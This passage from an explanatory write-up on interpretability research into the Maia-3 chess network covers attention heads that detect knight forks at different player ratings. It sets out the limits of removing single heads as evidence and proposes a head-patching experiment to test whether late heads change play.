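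Litman proposes that the early head does general work needed for all forks, such as finding valuable pieces, and that a higher rating brings in later, more specialized heads without switching the early one off. The attention patterns fit this. The early head connects squares with valuable pieces nearby on the diagonals, and the layer 5 head connects a valuable piece with squares from which a knight could fork it. These descriptions come from a single position, so they are a starting point for further tests. The opposite result would also have been reasonable, because a network that recognizes a fork early has more layers left to use it.

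The proposal is compatible with the finding in *Playing Dumb* that simple facts about the board can be read equally well from Maia-2 at every rating. In both networks, the rating might mostly change how strongly this information affects the move, but nobody has run the same experiment on both.

### What removing single heads cannot establish

A large effect from removing a head shows that the head matters for the moves tested, but not what the head does. Litman had learned this from the 5-million-parameter Maia-3. In *Fork around and find out part 2 one head does the summing*, removing head 5 in layer 5 lowered the score of knight forks by 2.9 on average, while removing any other head in that layer changed it by no more than 0.14. Without head 5, Maia-3 stopped ranking the fork first in 62 of 100 positions, which made the head look like a fork detector.

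A month later, Litman's *Fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* (2026) tested the same head on other moves. Removing the head hardly affected forks by pawns but raised the score of bad, quiet knight moves by 0.78. The head turned out to assess knight moves in general, and much of its effect was to lower the scores of pointless ones. Every earlier test had used good knight moves, so none could have revealed this. Testing on other moves could also change the description of the late heads in the larger network.

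Removing heads one at a time can also miss heads that supply the same information. If either of two heads is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both appear useless. If one stops supplying the information at a higher rating, the other would appear important there even though it hasn't changed. Removing heads in pairs or groups would reveal some of these cases.

The center of mass shows where in the network removing heads has an effect, which may not be where the computation happens. An early head might only pass on information that later layers turn into a decision, but the measure attributes the whole effect of removing it to the early layer. The measure also leaves out the other half of each layer, which processes each square separately and may shift differently with the rating.

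Most importantly, the study does not show that the late heads make Maia-3 play better. In the positions behind the main result, Maia-3 already chose the fork at a rating of 700, so it did not need the late heads' larger contribution to find the move. Positions where it misses the fork at 700 but plays it at 2500 would be more informative. *Playing Dumb* collected a million similar positions for Maia-2. One could run Maia-3 on such a position at 2500, copy the output of the two late heads into a run at 700, and see whether it plays the fork. CSSLab's code page, *Maia-3*, provides separate settings for the player's and the opponent's ratings, so the same test could also show whose rating increases the late heads' contribution.
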